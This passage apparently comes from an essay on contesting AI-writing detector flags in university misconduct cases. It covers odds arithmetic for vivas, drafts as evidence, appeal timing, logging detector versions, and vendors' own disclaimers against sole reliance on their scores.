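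Invented numbers can illustrate how much a viva adds. In the earlier example of 4,500 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, the odds that a flagged student used AI are 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent. Suppose that 60 percent of students who used AI cannot explain their essay, and that 20 percent of honest students cannot either. A failed viva then multiplies the odds by 60/20, to 13.5 to 1, or 93 percent. If the viva takes place months later and half of the honest students have forgotten their argument, a failure multiplies the odds only by 60/50, to 5.4 to 1, or 84 percent. In another complaint that the OIA upheld, the student had objected to such a delay, and the university had relied on the viva alone.

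The multiplication is valid only if the viva and the detector make their mistakes independently. A second detector that also penalises plain English adds much less evidence than its error rate suggests. Drafts and notes are better evidence because they come from the process of writing rather than the finished text, though a determined cheat can fabricate them. The OIA recommends asking for them explicitly.

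An appeal lets the institution correct its mistakes if someone new hears it and the student knows what they have to respond to. It should also happen reasonably quickly. WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026) describes a first-year student at Louisiana State University who had waited several weeks for a hearing after a flag she said was wrong.

Institutions can also monitor the detector by recording every flag, its outcome and the software version. Counting complaints is a poor substitute, since the OIA receives few about AI but suspects that students who get a light penalty may not bother to complain. The version matters because results can change between tests. Requarth quotes a test by James Taranto of the *Wall Street Journal*, who put three opinion articles through Pangram's website after researchers had used Pangram to label them. All three results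 differed from those in the researchers' database, and one article had changed from "mixed" to entirely human. An update to the detector is a likely reason, but an accused writer could not confirm this if the accuser had kept only a screenshot.

Detector companies disclose limits on how their results should be used. Turnitin states that its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and according to Requarth, Originality.ai's terms forbid any use of its output that could legally or materially affect the person concerned. Emi and Spero's 2024 report on Pangram likewise discourages using the classifier as the sole judge of academic integrity. Two years later, Spero was posting Pangram's verdicts on named journalists to social media and calling the verdicts "receipts".
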